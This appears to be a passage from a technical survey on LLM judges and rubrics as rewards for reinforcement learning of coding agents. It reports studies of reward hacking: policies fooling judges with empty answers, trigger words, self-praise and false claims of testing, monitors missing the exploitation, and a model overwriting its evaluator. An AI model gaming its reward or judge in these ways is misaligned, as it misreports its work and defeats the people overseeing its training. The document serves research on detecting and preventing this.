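The simplest instruction is to give one number, such as a rating of the application's ease of use from 1 to 10. This takes one model call per attempt. But the difference between a 6 and a 7 is undefined, and if the judge gives all eight attempts in a group a 7, the policy learns nothing from them. Shum and colleagues get finer scores by having the judge answer YES or NO when asked whether the agent resolved the request. The score is the probability the judge assigns to YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO, so two attempts that would both receive a YES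 can score 0.71 and 0.94.

In *pairwise comparison*, the judge sees two attempts and chooses the better one. *SWE-CRITIX* (Hu and Chong, 2026) cites earlier findings that language models judge better this way than when they assess one piece of work at a time. An attempt's reward can then be the share of its comparisons that it wins. However, comparing every pair in a group of eight takes 28 calls. Because each call covers two attempts, the judge reads seven times as much material as it would to score each attempt once. A group of 64 takes 2,016 calls and 63 times the material. A judge that has to choose a winner will also rank eight equally confusing forms, and GRPO will reinforce whichever ranked highest.

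A *rubric* is a list of written criteria that the judge marks one by one. If criterion $i$ has weight $w_i$ and the judge gives it the mark $s_i$, which is 1 if the work meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

A short rubric for the expense application might produce these marks:

| Criterion | Weight | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The total equals the sum of the approved expenses | 3 | 1 |
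| A volunteer can enter a bus fare without help | 3 | 0 |
| The calculations are separate from the pages | 2 | 1 |
| Error messages appear next to the field they concern | 1 | 1 |

The score is (3 + 0 + 2 + 1) / 9, or 0.67. If the judge wrongly credits the second criterion, an application that volunteers can't use without help gets a perfect score of 9 / 9, or 1.

In GRPO, even a smaller error can have the same effect. If seven attempts score 0.67 and the eighth gets a 1 by mistake, the eighth receives an advantage of 2.47, the same as a lone genuine success would receive under a pass-or-fail reward. The size of the gap doesn't matter because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so wrongly crediting one attempt with a criterion of weight 1 would also give it an advantage of 2.47 if the group's scores were otherwise identical.

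Another weakness of the formula is that an application with an easy form and wrong totals also scores 0.67, although the charity could tolerate an awkward form for a while but could not use wrong totals at all. A designer can avoid this by giving zero to any application that fails an essential criterion, but this makes the reward sparser.

A rubric takes more work to set up than a single rating because somebody has to write one for each task. One call to the judge can then mark all the criteria, and the designer can see which marks produced a score. But a rubric can't make the criteria objective. The judge still has to make a judgment about people it has never observed when it marks a criterion such as "A volunteer can enter a bus fare without help."

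### Rubrics written after reading the code

People could write the rubrics, but probably not for a million tasks. Raghavendra and colleagues at Scale AI had a language model write them. In their method, Agentic Rubrics, published in January 2026, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 gets the description of a software problem and up to 30 turns to explore the repository. It can search files, read code and run commands, but it cannot see the hidden tests, the accepted fix or the project's history.

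The agent then writes criteria with weights from 1 to 3, usually more than 20 per problem. They fall into four groups:

- whether the edits are small and in the right place;
- whether they meet the stated requirements;
- whether the agent avoided shortcuts such as weakening tests;
- whether the code should behave properly when it runs.

GPT-5 marks each criterion for a given patch without running any code, and the weighted formula turns the marks into a score.

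To test the rubrics, the researchers had two policies attempt each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified 16 times. For each problem, they selected the patch with the highest score, a procedure called *best-of-16* selection, and checked it with the hidden tests. Random selection gives a lower reference point, and the upper bound is the share of problems with at least one passing patch among the 16.

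| How the patch was selected | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Similarity to the other 15 patches | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a patch written by an agent | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| One direct verdict from the judge | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Agentic Rubrics | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Hidden tests (upper bound) | 51.4% | 65.6% |

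The rubrics closed about 63% of the gap between random choice and the upper bound for the weaker policy, and 56% for the stronger one. They beat a direct verdict, which requires no rubric, by only 3.5 and 4.0 points. The reported uncertainty of the 54.2% figure is about 2.2 points.

Much of that lead depended on reading the code first. When the same model wrote rubrics from the problem description alone, results fell by 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder and 4.0 for Qwen3-32B, leaving the rubric slightly behind the direct verdict for Qwen3-32B. Without the repository, the model often wrote criteria that were too vague to mark consistently, such as whether a patch changed the right part of the parser. With access, it could name the exact class and method. These results fit with Kumar's if choosing the right context is what matters, because Kumar's models received a fixed selection of surrounding code,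 while the rubric writer looked for what it needed.

The strength of the rubric writer also mattered. When Qwen3-Coder wrote the rubrics, the result for its own patches reached only about 45%, lower than with GPT-5's direct verdict. The stronger writer may have worked out much of the solution and put it into the criteria. One rubric specified which variable the patch should set, from which source and before which function call. A developer training the strongest model available has no stronger model to write such a rubric.

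The researchers also measured how well the scores matched the hidden test results across all of Qwen3-32B's patches, and obtained an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.886. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one, so the failing patch gets the higher score in about 11% of such pairs. Scoring at random would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect judge would get 1.

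In some of the mismatches, the rubric caught something that the tests missed. In one problem, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed when a user saved a figure that had tight margins and a smaller inset plot. A patch stopped the crash by reporting that the inset had zero size. It passed every test, but the saved figure no longer placed the inset correctly. The rubric included a criterion that insets must keep their position and size.

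In a sample of 100 problems, Raghavendra and colleagues looked at patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. GPT-5, with the tests and the accepted fix as a reference, classed 54% of these rejections as useful, most often because the patch had missed the root cause or an unusual case. It classed the other 46% as unhelpful, for example because the rubric accepted only one of several valid solutions. One criterion for a problem in the web framework Django limited changes to lines 1218 to 1230 of one file, so it would have penalized a correct fix elsewhere. Even human-written fixes that maintainers had accepted scored only 0.82 on average. GPT-5 both scored patches against the rubrics and assessed the rejections, so the 54% could well be too high.

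The judge marked 100 criteria five times each and gave 98 of them the same mark every time. This consistency doesn't show that the marks were correct, because a judge can repeat the same mistake.

This experiment used the score only to choose among finished patches, not to train a model. This limits the damage from a bad score, because a wrong choice affects only one problem and leaves the policy unchanged. Raghavendra and colleagues leave reinforcement learning on the rubrics to future work, and list reward hacking and changes in the policy during training among the difficulties.

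### Equal at selection, unequal in training

Shum and colleagues, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba's Qwen team, trained on a judge's score. They started with two judges that seemed equally good. When each one selected the best of several attempts, one raised the success rate by 4.7 points and the other by 4.5. But when they used the judges' scores as rewards, training with the first judge improved the policy steadily, while training with the second became unstable and collapsed.

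Best-of-$k$ selection depends only on which attempt the judge ranks first, so it succeeds if that attempt is correct, even if the judge orders the other 31 badly. In training, every score affects the update. If a failed attempt gets a high score, training makes its mistakes more likely, even if a better attempt scored higher. The AUC counts errors throughout the ranking, and the two judges' AUCs differed by 0.095.

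The researchers also stress *calibration*, which is how well the scores match actual success rates. Among attempts that score around 0.9, about 90% should be correct. To measure it, they sort attempts into ten bins by score and calculate the expected calibration error:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$|B_m|$ is the number of attempts in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of attempts, acc is the share of attempts in the bin that passed the tests, and conf is the average score of all attempts in the bin. The judge that worked in training was about three times better calibrated than the other.

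The case for the AUC seems stronger than the case for calibration. Shum and colleagues derive the importance of calibration from a simple training rule that uses raw scores, but in their own runs they subtract the group's mean from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does. A judge that adds 0.1 to every score is badly calibrated but produces the same update. Calibration errors therefore matter mainly when they differ between attempts at the same task. The experiment can't separate the effects of the two properties, because the judges differed in both and in their training data.

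The team's final judge, SWE-RM, is a 30-billion-parameter model trained on about 100,000 trajectories, each labelled by whether its tests passed. They then used it to train another model of the same size, with 16 attempts per task. The best reward combined the judge's score with test results. An attempt received 1 plus the judge's score if it passed, the score alone if it failed, and the score minus 0.5 if it never finished. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, a failing attempt could never get more than a passing one. But when all 16 attempts failed, the judge could still give them different scores, so the model could learn from a group that would otherwise have provided no training signal.

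The policy trained on this combined reward solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified on a single try, against 51.8% for the one trained on tests alone. Three points is not much on 500 problems, but the combined reward also led on four other sets of tasks, by 1.5 to 2.5 points. With the judge's score as the only reward, progress was faster at first but weaker later, and results on the four other sets were close to those of tests alone. A policy trained with a poorly calibrated judge that had a lower AUC did far worse. It scored 15.0 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, compared with 32.5 for the combined reward.

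SWE-RM learned to predict test results, and this kind of training does little to help a judge detect what the tests leave out. SWE-RM could help train an agent on repositories with poor tests, but it would not have learned to judge whether a volunteer understands the expense form.

### How many failures a trained judge accepts

SWE-Critix, which Hu and Chong released in October 2026, is a newer judge trained on test results. It reads a trajectory of up to 64,000 tokens and writes an analysis before giving its verdict. The researchers first had GPT-5.5 compare successful and failed attempts at the same problem, and trained a 30-billion-parameter model on its explanations. They then used GRPO to train the judge itself, with a reward of +1 when its verdict matched the tests and −1 when it didn't.

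On more than 43,000 new trajectories, accuracy rose from 57% for the original model to 66% after the explanations and 78% after GRPO. About 66% of these trajectories were successes, so a judge that always answered YES would also have reached 66%. The original model came close to always answering YES, correctly identifying only 51 of the 14,704 failed attempts. Nearly 10% of its answers were not in the required format.

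The final judge accepted 36% of the failed attempts as good. This share is its *false-positive rate*, and 36% is high for a reward because every accepted failure may receive a positive advantage. Hu and Chong leave using SWE-Critix as a reward to future work.

### Judging the steps instead of the product

In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), including researchers from ByteDance Seed, used a rubric to encourage useful steps and discourage wasted ones. A single reward for the whole attempt does not distinguish between them. The rubric has four equally weighted criteria for an agent's steps: following a sensible workflow, gaining information, planning, and avoiding errors.

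At each turn, the policy proposed several actions. A judge scored each from 0 to 4 on every criterion and picked the one with the highest total, and only that action ran. In another version, the judge compared segments of five or seven steps two at a time, because scoring all the segments together would have made the prompt too long. The team kept an attempt only if it passed the tests at the end, and fine-tuned the policy on 500 such attempts. The rubric score therefore determined which examples the policy would imitate and was not used as a reward in reinforcement learning.

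The policy solved 28.0% of SWE-bench Verified before this training and 36.6% after training on attempts filtered by tests alone. It solved 39.3% after training with the judge choosing among three actions per turn, and 42.6% with the judge choosing among five. The two versions with segments solved 40.2% and 40.5%. The policy trained with five candidates per turn also averaged fewer turns (32.0 instead of 35.2) and made avoidable errors in fewer attempts (27.8% instead of 32.7%).

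The judge's prompt included the accepted fix, which would not exist for a new product. The judge could recognize a useful step partly because it knew where the bug was. This probably explains some of the improvement, and may explain why the method helped even a policy that was stronger than the judge. That policy's score rose from 48.0% to 50.6% with the method, but was 46.8% after training on attempts filtered by tests alone.

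### When rubrics supply the reward and measure the gain

*Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO* (Dumitru, Rane and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run at Scale that used the rubric score as the reward. The tasks involved finding and combining information with tools such as databases, calendars and customer-support systems. Each of the 3,000 training samples had its own rubric, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked each criterion as passed or failed. The reward was the share of essential criteria passed, so an agent that passed three of five received 0.6.

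The policy, Qwen2.5-14B, improved on MCP Atlas, a benchmark of similar tasks:

| Measure on MCP Atlas | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of rubric criteria | 23.5% | 30.4% |
| Tasks with a score of at least 0.50 | 15.8% | 31.9% |
| Tasks with a score of at least 0.75 | 7.7% | 17.3% |

MCP Atlas also grades with rubrics, so rubrics were used both to reward the agent and to measure its gain. These figures could therefore have risen even if the policy had learned to satisfy judges without doing better work. However, Dumitru and colleagues report changes in behaviour that are harder to explain that way. The trained agent made fewer failed tool calls and usually declared itself finished, while the original often ran until it hit the limit.

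They credit the partial scores for much of the improvement, since a reward only for complete success would have given most groups no signal. That is plausible, but they report no run with such a reward for comparison. Scale also has an interest in the result, because it invites readers to ask about its training dataset. Their sample task had definite answers that a judge could check against a known figure, such as the number of billing tickets created in early November. A judge has no such figure when it grades how friendly a form is.

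### What developers report

Recent reports on open models describe judges in limited roles, such as scoring code repairs for NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* and withdrawing rewards when agents cheated in Reflection's training run. The papers from the Qwen and ByteDance Seed teams describe experiments rather than the training of a released model. In all of these uses, judges assess whether code is correct, whether an agent cheated or how efficiently it worked, but not whether people would find the software easy to use.

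### What it costs to judge every attempt

Raghavendra and colleagues paid an average of $0.245 to write a rubric for one problem and $0.003 to grade each patch, so a problem with 16 attempts cost $0.293 in total. Having an agent write tests cost about twice as much as writing a rubric ($0.499 per problem), but running them cost only $0.001 per patch. Rubrics are therefore cheaper up to about 127 attempts per problem.

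At these prices, rubrics for one million tasks would cost about $245,000 in a run the size of Reflection's, and grading 100 million attempts would cost $300,000. These sums are only illustrative, because longer tasks need longer rubrics and their patches take more reading.

A trained judge requires compute for training as well as grading. SWE-RM took about 20 hours to train on four nodes of H100 GPUs. It produces only one token per verdict, and according to Shum and colleagues it can run on two older A100 GPUs. SWE-Critix writes out its reasoning, so both training and grading take more compute. Its reinforcement learning stage alone used 128 Huawei chips for about 533 hours, or roughly 68,000 chip-hours.

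All of these prices are for judges that only read the agent's work. To try out the expense form, a judge needs a running copy of the application and a model call for nearly every click, for each of the eight attempts in a group. Judging ease of use is therefore likely to cost far more than $0.003 per attempt.

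## How a policy learns to exploit a judge's errors

How much harm a judge's mistake does depends mainly on whether the policy can cause it. Some frequent mistakes therefore do little harm, while others that are very rare at the start can ruin a training run.

### Bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

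$$J(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \varepsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the work $y$ as an answer to the request $x$. The bias $B$ is the amount the judge adds or subtracts because of features that don't affect quality. The noise $\varepsilon$ varies at random from one score to the next.

Suppose the judge adds 0.1 to the expense application's score whenever its welcome page claims that it was "designed with volunteers in mind", and that its scores also vary at random by about 0.2. In a single group of eight attempts, the noise affects the scores more than the sentence does. Over many groups, the noise averages out but the bias remains, so more training makes the bias easier to learn. After 100 attempts with the sentence and 100 without it, noise shifts the difference between their average scores by about 0.03. After 10,000 of each, the shift is only about 0.003,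 while the bias is still 0.1.

Subtracting the group's mean score removes a bias that affects all eight attempts equally. If only three attempts contain a sentence that the judge overrates, those three still score above the others, and training makes the sentence more common. Once every attempt contains it, the bias cancels out, so training stops reinforcing the sentence but doesn't discourage it either.

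A similar argument applies to a judge that only accepts or rejects. *Checking the Checkers* gives the average reward when errors are random, with $\rho^+$ as the rate of accepting bad work, $\rho^-$ as the rate of rejecting good work, and $r^*$ as 1 for good work and 0 for bad:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*$$

If a judge accepts 30% of bad applications and rejects 10% of good ones, bad work gets an average reward of 0.3 and good work gets 0.9. The difference is 0.6, instead of 1 with a perfect judge, so the policy should still learn the right thing, but more slowly. Random errors reverse the direction of learning only if the two error rates add up to more than 100%.

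Experiments partly support the formula. In one study that the survey cites, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without the flips. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% were flipped, which the formula does not predict. Noise tends to average out, but how much a given model tolerates has to be tested.

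### Errors the policy can trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares random errors with errors that depend on what the model writes. The models had to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check such sums perfectly, so the researchers could add one kind of error at a time to the checker and still measure the models' true accuracy.

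| Error planted in the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes, at rates of 20% or 50% | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common way of setting out formulas | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts anything containing the word "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
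| Accepts anything containing the word "python" | Falls almost to zero |

When the checker wrongly rejected a format, the models learned to avoid it, so the error did little lasting damage. Wrongly accepting near misses did more harm, because by about step 50 the checker accepted almost every attempt, which left the models little to learn from.

According to the figures in *Checking the Checkers*, accuracy was 85.6% with a perfect checker, 64.3% with one that mistakenly gave full reward for the word "Certainly", and 0.6% with one that did the same for "python". Models trained with the "Certainly" error opened politely and then mostly did the sum correctly, while those trained with the "python" error wrote something that looked like a program and then made up its output. Training reinforced the whole habit that came with each word, and making up outputs is incompatible with getting sums right.

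Egashira and colleagues also found that an error the checker rarely makes at the start of training can lead to complete collapse, because the policy later produces what triggers it far more often. A judge's error rate before training is therefore a poor predictor of the damage its errors will do.

Researchers had seen rewards diverge from quality before anyone used LLM judges in this way. In the 2023 paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton optimized language models against learned models of preference, with a separate "gold" reward model standing in for people. During optimization, the learned model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, a pattern they called *overoptimization*. This is a reason not to train too long on an imperfect reward, but the curve doesn't show which flaw the policy has found.

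### Judges that accept empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found one such flaw by accident, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions from the web. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received the question, the correct answer and the policy's response, and decided whether the response matched the correct answer. During training, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy was then given 5,000 new questions, and 94% of its responses consisted only of the words "Thought Process:". The judge marked about 90% of the policy's responses as correct.

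The researchers then tested ten such responses on a range of judges, using five sets of questions in mathematics and general reasoning. The responses included a blank space, a colon, "Solution" in several languages, and "Let's solve this problem step by step." None contains an answer, so a judge should reject all of them.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% |
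| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained on 160,000 graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained on the same answers plus 20,000 with no content | 0.1% | 2.9% |

These judges graded ordinary responses well. On 500 such responses, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct agreed with human graders at a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. But it had rarely been given responses with no substantive content, because models seldom write them when trying to answer a question. Tests of judges usually use ordinary answers, so they miss this weakness.

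Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves and then compare the correct answer with their own solution instead of with the response. They found some support for this when they left the question out of the judge's prompt and Qwen2.5-72B's average error rate on the MATH benchmark fell from 78.7% to 2.8%. But on a set of general reasoning questions it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation is incomplete. Leaving out the request also doesn't help a judge grade an expense form, because there is no correct answer to compare the form with.

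To retrain a judge, the researchers had GPT-4o mini answer 20,000 questions and kept only the first sentence of each answer, which is usually an announcement such as "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode." They labelled these sentences as wrong and added them to 160,000 graded answers from earlier work. The new data contained none of the ten test responses, and the retrained 7-billion-parameter judge accepted them in 0.1% of cases. Its agreement with human graders was 0.90.

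Most of the improvement came from retraining the same model on the 160,000 graded answers alone, which cut the average error rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. Adding the sentences mattered more for the worst case, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. These rates were measured on a fixed list of responses, but a policy that trains against the judge for thousands of steps can try responses that are not on the list.

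The judges in the table date from 2024 and 2025. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports a similar audit of two newer open models on 471 maths problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of 14 empty or deceptive responses on at most 1.5% of the problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also rejected nearly all of them, but it accepted a single opening brace, "{", on 84.7% of the problems. One error that frequent is enough to spoil a training run if the policy finds it.

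### Exposure

A judge's false-positive rate does not show whether a policy will exploit the judge's errors, because the policy must first produce an output that triggers them. For example, a judge that wrongly rewards an opening brace is not a concern if the policy never answers with one.

Lyu and colleagues recount a puzzling result from earlier work on maths judges. A study led by Yuzhen Huang found that a small judge accepted many meaningless answers in tests, yet the policy did not exploit it in training. The policy did exploit a more accurate judge that the same team had made by fine-tuning the small one.

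Lyu and colleagues propose to predict such outcomes by multiplying how often the policy produces a flawed pattern by how often the judge accepts it. They call the result the pattern's *exposure*. With $N$ attempts per training step, it is

$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot \hat p \cdot \mathrm{FPR}$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of attempts that show the pattern and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for it. Exposure is the number of undeserved rewards that the pattern can expect to earn per step when training starts.

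Suppose the policy makes 256 attempts at expense applications per step. In 2% of them, it adds a note falsely claiming that volunteers tested the form, and the judge accepts the note as true 60% of the time. In 1%, it adds a help page that only repeats the field labels, and the judge accepts this as real help 90% of the time.

| Pattern | Share of attempts | Judge accepts | Undeserved rewards per step |
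|---|---|---|---|
| False note about testing | 2% | 60% | 256 × 0.02 × 0.6 = 3.1 |
| Useless help page | 1% | 90% | 256 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 2.3 |

The policy should learn to write the false note first because it earns more rewards, even though the judge catches 40% of the notes and only 10% of the help pages. This lead grows because each rewarded note makes further notes more likely, so the next batch contains more of them and they earn more rewards. A developer who fixed only the error the judge misses most often would work on the help pages and leave the false notes, which are the bigger danger.

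### A test with planted flaws

To test the prediction, Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems whose answers are whole numbers. An LLM judge was the only source of reward. A separate program checked the answers without affecting the reward, so the researchers could see when the judge was wrong.

They looked at 14 kinds of flawed response, such as empty symbols, a fake system message, or the claim "After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct." Only 19 of the untrained model's 174,760 responses had any of these flaws, which would give an exposure below 0.03 even with a judge that accepted everything. The researchers therefore planted the flaws before the reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned the model on 2,000 examples in which they had replaced some of the correct answers with flawed ones, at rates of 0.3%, 1.2%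 or 4% for each kind. They rotated these rates between runs, so that a pattern that was common in one run was rare in another while the judge stayed equally vulnerable to it.

The 36 main runs used seven judges. Each had 300 steps, with 32 problems per step and eight attempts at each problem. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited when wrong but accepted responses with that pattern had risen by at least five percentage points in two successive checks. This happened in 12 runs.

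| Predictor, measured before training | First exploited pattern predicted correctly | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| Judge's false-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| How often the policy produces the pattern, alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | can't rank patterns | 0.379 |

The AUC, computed on 24 of the runs, measures how well each predictor separates exploited patterns from unexploited ones. By this measure, the false-positive rate alone does nearly as well as exposure. The false-positive rate is fairly good at predicting which patterns will be exploited, but poor at predicting which of them the policy will find first. The 12 correct predictions are not fully independent, because the runs started from only three fine-tuned policies.

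A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers predicted exploitation worse than guessing would, with an AUC of 0.379. If anything, the policy exploited the more accurate judges slightly more often. This figure comes from only four judges, too few to conclude that accuracy is harmful, but the two judges from the earlier puzzle show how accuracy can mislead. The fine-tuned judge graded 97.9% of ordinary answers correctly, and the original graded 93.3% correctly. But the fine-tuned judge accepted an opening brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one of three.

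In six more runs, the researchers planted only two patterns per run, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and chose them so that the pattern with the higher exposure scored lower on one of exposure's two components. In one run, which closely resembled the expense example, the policy produced the claim about advanced algorithms in 2.1% of responses, and the judge accepted it 61% of the time. The policy produced another empty claim, "Correct. This can be proven by applying the following theorems", in 0.6% of responses, and the judge accepted it 90% of the time. The claim about advanced algorithms had an exposure of 3.33, compared with 1.35 for the other, and the policy exploited it first, at step 60. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first in all six runs.

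Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. Across the main runs, the starting step was about inversely proportional to exposure. The fitted formula predicts a start at about step 89 for the false testing note (exposure 3.1) and, without a competing pattern, at about step 119 for the useless help page (exposure 2.3). In the six runs with two patterns, exploitation began earlier than predicted, at 62% to 73% of the expected step, but always within the uncertainty range the researchers had recorded beforehand.

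### Hard tasks, blocked flaws and takeovers

All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the original model solved in one or two of eight attempts. On easy problems, solved in five to seven of eight, even patterns with an exposure as high as 9.4 did not spread. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to GRPO, which gives an accepted attempt a larger advantage when few others in its group are accepted. The mix of sources also differed between hard and easy problems, but the gap in advantages remained when the researchers looked at one source alone. This is a problem for developers because they tend to remove easy tasks from their training sets, which leaves the hard ones where exploitation occurred.

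The researchers also repeated four runs with a rule that always rejected one pattern. In two of them, the rule blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the policy exploited the same pattern as before, since it had never used the blocked one. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited. The policy exploited a different pattern instead, starting only 10 and 20 steps later.

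Exposure predicted the first exploited pattern in three of these four runs. In the fourth, it predicted a fake system message, which the judge accepted 30% of the time. The judge accepted 26% of all the policy's responses to these problems, so the message received barely more reward than the average response and never spread. A pattern spreads only if the judge accepts it more often than the rest of the group. Lyu and colleagues therefore also tested a score that accounts for the judge's average acceptance rate, and it separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did (0.993 against 0.974).

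The same principle explains why another pattern can replace the first one the policy exploits. Once the first pattern fills most of each group, the group's average reward is close to that pattern's acceptance rate. If the judge accepts it 61% of the time, it no longer earns an advantage over the other attempts in the group, but a pattern accepted 90% of the time still does. In three of the four runs where exposure and the false-positive rate pointed to different patterns, the one the judge accepted more often took over 10 to 130 steps later. In the expense example, the useless help page could eventually replace the false note if the policy was still producing help pages at that point.

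The study's main weakness is that the flawed responses were planted. They made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, and in three control runs without them the policy exploited nothing. The experiment therefore provides a lot of evidence about the order in which a policy finds flaws that it already produces, but very little about how often it would start to produce them by itself. It also covers only one small model, short mathematical answers and 14 patterns known in advance.

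### A judge with one known bias

Empty answers are an extreme case, and a person who glanced at the output would notice them. Wang and colleagues studied subtler biases with CHERRL, a training environment in which they add a known bias to a judge's score. One judge marks a response against a rubric as usual. Another checks only for a particular feature and returns 1 if it is there. The policy receives

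$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

where $b$ is the second judge's verdict. The researchers record both parts separately, so they can see whether a rising reward comes from better answers or from the bonus.

The researchers trained the policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, to follow detailed instructions and to answer health questions from the HealthBench dataset. For each task, they tested four biases in the judge: a preference for particular words (such as "empower" in one task and "feel free" in the other), for warm or reassuring phrases, for the model's praise of its own answer, or for a fixed structure.

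The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings. The table gives the step at which this began. The researchers defined it as the step when the bonus had visibly raised the reward and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers. The number in brackets is an odds ratio.

| Bias | Instruction following | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | step 116 (1.09) | step 91 (0.91) |
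| Warm phrases | not exploited | step 68 (1.02) |
| Self-praise | step 478 (0.53) | step 460 (0.57) |
| Fixed structure | step 301 (0.86) | not exploited |

The researchers explain the differences with an odds ratio, which compares the odds that a good answer contains the feature with the odds that a poor answer does, using responses from the first 60 steps. The ratio was close to 1 for warm phrases, meaning they were about as common in good answers as in poor ones. Training on quality therefore did not discourage them, and the policy soon learned to use them to get the bonus. The odds of self-praise were only about half as high in good answers as in poor ones. An answer that praised itself therefore tended to lose on quality some of what it gained from the bonus, and the policy took hundreds of steps longer to learn to use self-praise.

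This is plausible, but it rests on six runs, and the odds ratio ignores how common a feature is. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy never exploited two of the biases because the features were too rare, which is closer to the idea of exposure. The two accounts seem compatible. Every bias in CHERRL carried the same bonus, so the differences in timing had to come from how the policy wrote, including how often it produced the feature and what else came with it. The size of the bonus also affected timing. For the favoured words on health questions, exploitation began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1.

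A policy can also find a bias but struggle to exploit it. Most of the features spread quickly once exploitation had begun, but the fixed structure took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers, whatever the size of the bonus. The small model was bad at producing this structure. When asked for it directly, the model succeeded in 66% of trials, compared with at least 95% for the other three features.

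Training with a biased judge produced worse answers than training with the clean one. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training with the clean judge. It reached only 44.4 when the judge was biased towards particular words and 43.2 when it was biased towards warm phrases, so these biases cancelled much of the improvement. With the bias towards self-praise, which the policy took longest to find on these questions, the score fell to 36.1, well below where it started. As with the word "python", this is probably because the rewarded feature came with bad answers.

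Someone relying on a second evaluation could easily have missed this. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark on which another language model compares answers, the model that had learned to praise itself while following instructions scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the model trained with the clean judge. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's judge favored the same features as the biased judge.

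The exploitation was not obvious from single answers either. The researchers gave several monitoring systems the training logs without the separate clean scores. A monitor that examined a few answers from each of 16 points in training, one point at a time, flagged none of the three exploited runs on health questions. An agent that could compare early answers with late ones and count recurring phrases detected all six cases and was off by 20 steps on average. Ending one answer with "Feel free to ask" is polite, and it looks suspicious only when nearly every answer ends that way.

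CHERRL's clean judge is also a language model, with whatever biases it already had. Two of the researchers graded responses from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. This agreement is close enough to detect a fall from 47.4 to 36.1, but the check was small.

### From short answers to software

In all of these experiments, the policy wrote one short text in reply to one question, with no files, tools or users. The same mechanism should still apply to agents, because GRPO compares attempts in the same way whether they are answers to arithmetic problems or expense applications. An agent also has more places to put a sentence that pleases the judge, because it writes comments, commit messages, help pages and a final report, and the judge may read all of them.

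The closest results from programming are consistent with this, although they concern different weaknesses. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which a small model could overwrite the program that evaluated its code. By the end, the model did so in 99.9% of attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems. Shum and colleagues trained software agents with a flawed LLM judge, but their results do not identify a specific pattern that the policy had learned to exploit.

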